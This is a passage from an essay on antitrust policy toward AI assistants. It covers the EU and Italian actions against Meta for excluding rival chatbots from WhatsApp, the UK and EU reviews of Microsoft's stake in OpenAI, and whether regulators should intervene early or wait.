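The European cases over WhatsApp have moved much faster. In July 2025 the Italian competition authority began investigating whether Meta had abused a dominant position by building Meta AI into the app. The authority's theory of harm was tying, in which a firm attaches a second product to a dominant one and so gains users that the second product did not attract by itself. Rivals may then find those early users hard to win back.

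In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for businesses on WhatsApp. A shop or an airline could still answer customers with a chatbot, but a company whose main product was an AI assistant could no longer offer it there. The terms raised a different concern, foreclosure, because they would leave Meta's own assistant as the only one on the app. The Italian authority widened its case and in December ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month.

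The advice in Petit's book can be applied to each of the two practices, although his own post on Meta AI takes no position on either. On this reading, Meta enters an untipped market when it adds an assistant to WhatsApp, which Petit wants the law to encourage. But by shutting out other assistants, it uses its power in a tipped market to avoid competition in the new one. Meta could therefore keep its assistant in WhatsApp but would have to let rivals in.

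Meta then offered to admit rivals for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors", as Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. It was the EU's first interim order since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

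Meta said it would appeal. It complained that the order lets "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. It had also told the Commission that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their chatbots put technical pressure on the system. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, MLex's summary of the full decision released in October 2026.

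Meta's claim that rivals can do without WhatsApp is reasonable for OpenAI, which has over a billion users, but much weaker for a start-up. The claim also matters less in law than it once did. EU courts used to require a dominant firm to share a facility only if rivals could not do without it. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on another Italian case, about Google's in-car system Android Auto, and relaxed that rule for platforms that a firm has designed for outsiders to use.

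Setting a price is more difficult, because it is the regulator's task that Akman warned about. The Commission has avoided it for now by restoring Meta's earlier terms, which include free service messages. A final decision could not do this as easily, because free access would become a subsidy if it were made permanent rather than kept as a temporary safeguard.

Similar disputes are likely as assistants become agents that shop and make bookings, a subject the French competition authority also took up in 2026. ICLE observes that AI newcomers try to reach users by getting their products embedded in many platforms. They therefore need the cooperation of companies whose interfaces they may replace. Perplexity, for example, needed Amazon's cooperation when its agent began shopping there.

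### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Merger control allows an authority to act before a market tips, but it applies only when one company gains enough influence over another. Under EU law, that means lasting control, defined as decisive influence over the other company's strategy. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI gave it a right to a large share of OpenAI's profits but no vote on its board. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that the Commission had found no lasting control. She said it would instead examine whether exclusivity clauses in the companies' agreement harmed competitors.

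The United Kingdom has a lower threshold, material influence, which a minority investor meets if it can sway a company's policy. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held this kind of influence since 2019 but had not since gained actual control of OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI's growing freedom to buy computing power elsewhere supported that conclusion. British law normally gives the authority four months to act after a completed deal becomes public, so the deadline for acting on the 2019 investment had long passed. At the time of that investment, OpenAI was a research laboratory, and it launched ChatGPT three years later.

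The legal test misses part of the economic problem. Suppose Microsoft receives 49% of OpenAI's profits and its assistant wins a customer worth 10 in profit from ChatGPT. Microsoft gains 10 but loses 4.9 through its stake, so its gain from competing falls by almost half even though it doesn't control OpenAI. The Arm case that Petit defends offers little guidance here, because Nvidia was trying to buy all of Arm and nobody doubted that it would gain control.

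Still, the decision not to intervene looks fairly sound in hindsight. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The scrutiny and OpenAI's need for more computing power than Microsoft could provide may both have helped to loosen the partnership.

### Acting early or waiting

The main argument for early action is that a victory in court may be worthless once a market has tipped. Ribera made this argument when she announced the WhatsApp order, saying that damage can happen quickly and that companies might be forced out. The Google litigation supports her, since it has lasted six years and rivals have not recovered the users they might have won in the meantime.

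The argument for waiting is that mistaken intervention can do harm. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes the US Supreme Court's warning that wrongful findings "chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect". An early order can also help the wrong firms. OpenAI, which already has one of the most popular assistants, is among those that gain from free access to WhatsApp. If a company cannot close a platform once it has opened it, it may keep its next one closed, which would leave newcomers worse off.

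Whether to intervene depends partly on how much harm a mistaken order would do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Meta's exclusion of rivals would tip the market for assistants, with a harm to users of 100, and that an order would prevent this. Acting then prevents an expected harm of 20. If a mistaken order does a harm of 15, the 80% chance of a mistake makes the expected harm from acting 12, and the authority should act. If a mistaken order does a harm of 30, the expected harm is 24, and the authority should wait. Temporary access is closer to the less harmful case, since the Commission can withdraw it, while a breakup is very hard to undo. But the order may run for three years, which is a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT was only three and a half years old when the Commission issued the order.

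The US case against Meta shows what can happen when enforcers wait. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission sued over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 a judge ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, largely because of competition from TikTok and YouTube. That is good evidence for Petit's view that a tipped market can become untipped, but it does little to show whether users would have been better off in the intervening decade with an independent Instagram.

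Petit's own warning about time inconsistency counts more against late intervention than early intervention. Breaking up a company ten years after an acquisition undermines investments it made in the belief that the deal was safe. A rule that a company knows before it builds its assistant does not have this effect, although the authority has to set it using much poorer evidence.
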